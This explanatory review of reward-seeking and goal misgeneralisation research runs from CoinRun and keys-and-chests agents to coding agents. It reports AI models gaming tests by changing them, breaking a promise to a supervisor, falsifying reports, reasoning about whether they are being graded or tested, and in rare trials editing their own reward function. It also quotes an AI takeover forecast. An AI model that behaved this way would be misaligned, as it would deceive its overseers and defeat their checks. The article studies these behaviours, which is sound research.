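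Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect capable models that train on many tasks to learn to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores the model) rewards, and then do it. This earns a high score under almost any reward function, so nearly every task can strengthen it, whereas a skill such as recognising trash helps with only one kind of task. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

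The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Turner claims that trained agents won't primarily value the reward signal for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to also include a model that wants the grader's approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Turner has also become less confident in this claim since 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

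| Situation | Agent that pursues something that went along with reward | Agent that pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards the intended task | Does the task | Does the task |
| The grader accepts a familiar cheat | May cheat out of habit | Cheats |
| The agent learns that the grader wants something new | Mostly carries on as before | Changes its behaviour to match |
| The agent can raise the signal without doing the task | Leaves the signal alone | Raises the signal |

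Only the last two situations clearly separate the views.

### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with small games show that a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun from its pixels. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many for them to memorise a route through each.

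The researchers then put the coin in random places and let the agents play without further training. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped up and down indefinitely.

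The reward function was correct in every level, including the test levels. But in training, "go to the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place and earned the same return $G$, so the updates could not favour one over the other. The network learned whichever was easier, which was apparently going right.

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations after training on a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. In a simple grid, they constructed paths that led to where the goal had been during training. Their method gave these paths a 99.99 percent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7 percent for paths that mostly wandered at random.

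### What the network valued

The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the return and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible.

They then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that pursued high estimates should have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor was therefore pursuing neither the coin nor high estimates from the critic.

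The CoinRun result fits Turner's argument closely, but it is weak evidence against the view of Højmark and colleagues, because the network saw only pixels and had no knowledge of graders for training to strengthen.

### Varying the training levels

Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Out of 100,000 levels, that is 2,000 in which an agent that runs to the end earns nothing unless it happens to hit the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was also enough for the agent to find coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

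Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Similarly, an agent trained on Pac-Man levels where the power pills are always in the corners could learn to go to the corners.

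Variation helps only if it separates the intended goal from whatever the agent would otherwise learn, and the designer may not know what that is. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, but nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

### Keys and chests

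An agent can also come to pursue a means as a goal. Langosco and colleagues also tested a keys-and-chests game, in which the agent earns a reward for opening a chest and each chest uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key, but the test had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn as a goal because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

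*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training on some levels doesn't correct this mistake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them slightly too early but still opens chests, so it loses little reward. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for at least seven keys it can't use. Even on levels like this, the correction may be weak. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of a chest by only about 10 percent.

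### Cheating on coding tests

Unlike these agents, language models have learned what tests and graders are. Developers often reward coding agents for passing tests, and an agent can sometimes pass without solving the task, for example by changing the tests. This is called reward hacking. Researchers can measure it with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a solution that follows the instructions always fails.

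In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of impossible tasks, but only slightly on a second set.

The researchers also tested whether a model would resist learning to hack if they first taught it a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. It still learned to hack the coding tasks, and rewarding it for following the rules in conversation during the same training made no difference. On short text tasks unlike the coding tasks, the models that had learned the rules hacked about half as often as the one that hadn't. But on one coding benchmark, other language models acting as monitors caught fewer of the rule-trained models' hacks.

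Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models and settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, according to Højmark and colleagues. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the part of its o3 model's training that it studied.

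These rates fit both views. A model may change a test because it has worked out that doing so will satisfy the grader, or because training has made changing tests a habit.

### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of the other behaviours a model picks up when it learns to cheat in training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training. In their account, such models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training because they treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. It narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what the grader rewards, but it can still have unwanted effects in other settings.

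Khursheed and colleagues found that hacking led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere. After their model had learned to hack, extreme misbehaviour on unrelated questions stayed near zero, and harmful actions in a separate test for agents became only slightly more common. This is evidence against the idea that hacking always leads to widespread misbehaviour, but it comes from one fairly small model.

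OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. The result is weaker evidence about the effects of cheating, because o3 had rarely managed to cheat.

### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. It became more common during the part of o3's training that came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Metagaming in general also rose in tests of engineering ability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

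Later training had very uneven effects. The table compares a late checkpoint (a saved version from before safety training) with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming, checkpoint | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Quiz where a high score blocks the model's deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
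| Records that exceed a permitted limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the last test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing such thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with its coding agent and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT turns. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than its training checkpoints, probably because safety training came in between.

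A model's written reasoning alone can't settle the dispute. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a high reward, it may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI.

Evidence from the models' internal activity is harder to dismiss. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, but this doesn't show that reward was the model's goal.

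### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment for the third situation in the table of predictions, where the agent learns that the grader wants something new:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos.
2. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
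3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents described only what the grader and the leaders want, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Including the leaders also matters because, in early experiments that changed only one party's preferences, models often assumed that others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its users.

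In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can then finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3 broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher under the first belief than under the second, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so it may already have been acting as if graders reward finishing. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

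The researchers also tried harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If the model writes in a given style at rate $R_1$ when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and at rate $R_2$ when the preferences are reversed, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, $\Delta$ rose during o3's training whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. It changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

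Finally, they tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a narrow habit of changing tests would not explain the increase.

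This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because an agent with fixed habits should not change its behaviour so much when only its beliefs about the grader change. However, the o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake.

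Designers could fix the CoinRun agent by training it on more varied levels, where going right sometimes missed the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores well on every training task, so adding more tasks creates no pressure to change it unless the grader catches something the model didn't predict.

### Habits or flexible pursuit

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The main example of a reflex is Claude Opus making its work look more successful than it is. The model is easily led to acknowledge that the user dislikes this, but it is very hard to get it to stop. A model that flexibly pursued the user's approval would stop, so this looks more like a habit left over from training.

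Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote both OpenAI's work on metagaming and the experiment with invented documents, replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. nostalgebraist accepted this in the same discussion but maintained that it depends on the context and probably appears in only part of ordinary use. The two positions are compatible. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of task.

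Other commenters suggested reasons for the difference. One thought that models behave worse in long unsupervised runs than in short ones that a person often checks. Another pointed out that realistic prompts and complex graders make it harder to guess what earns reward, so the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. If that is right, developers can reduce the problem by changing how they train models, at least while their graders can still judge the work.

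Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, is less optimistic. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The o3 experiments support this claim.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano went much further, opening the lectures by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. That forecast also depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether anyone could stop such a system, which the experiments don't address. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help only for the next few generations of models.

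The evidence on tampering with the reward signal still favours Turner's view. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that reliably chooses more reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. A model would count against this prediction if it chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the signal. The experiments with o3 didn't offer the model a choice between more reward and finishing the task.
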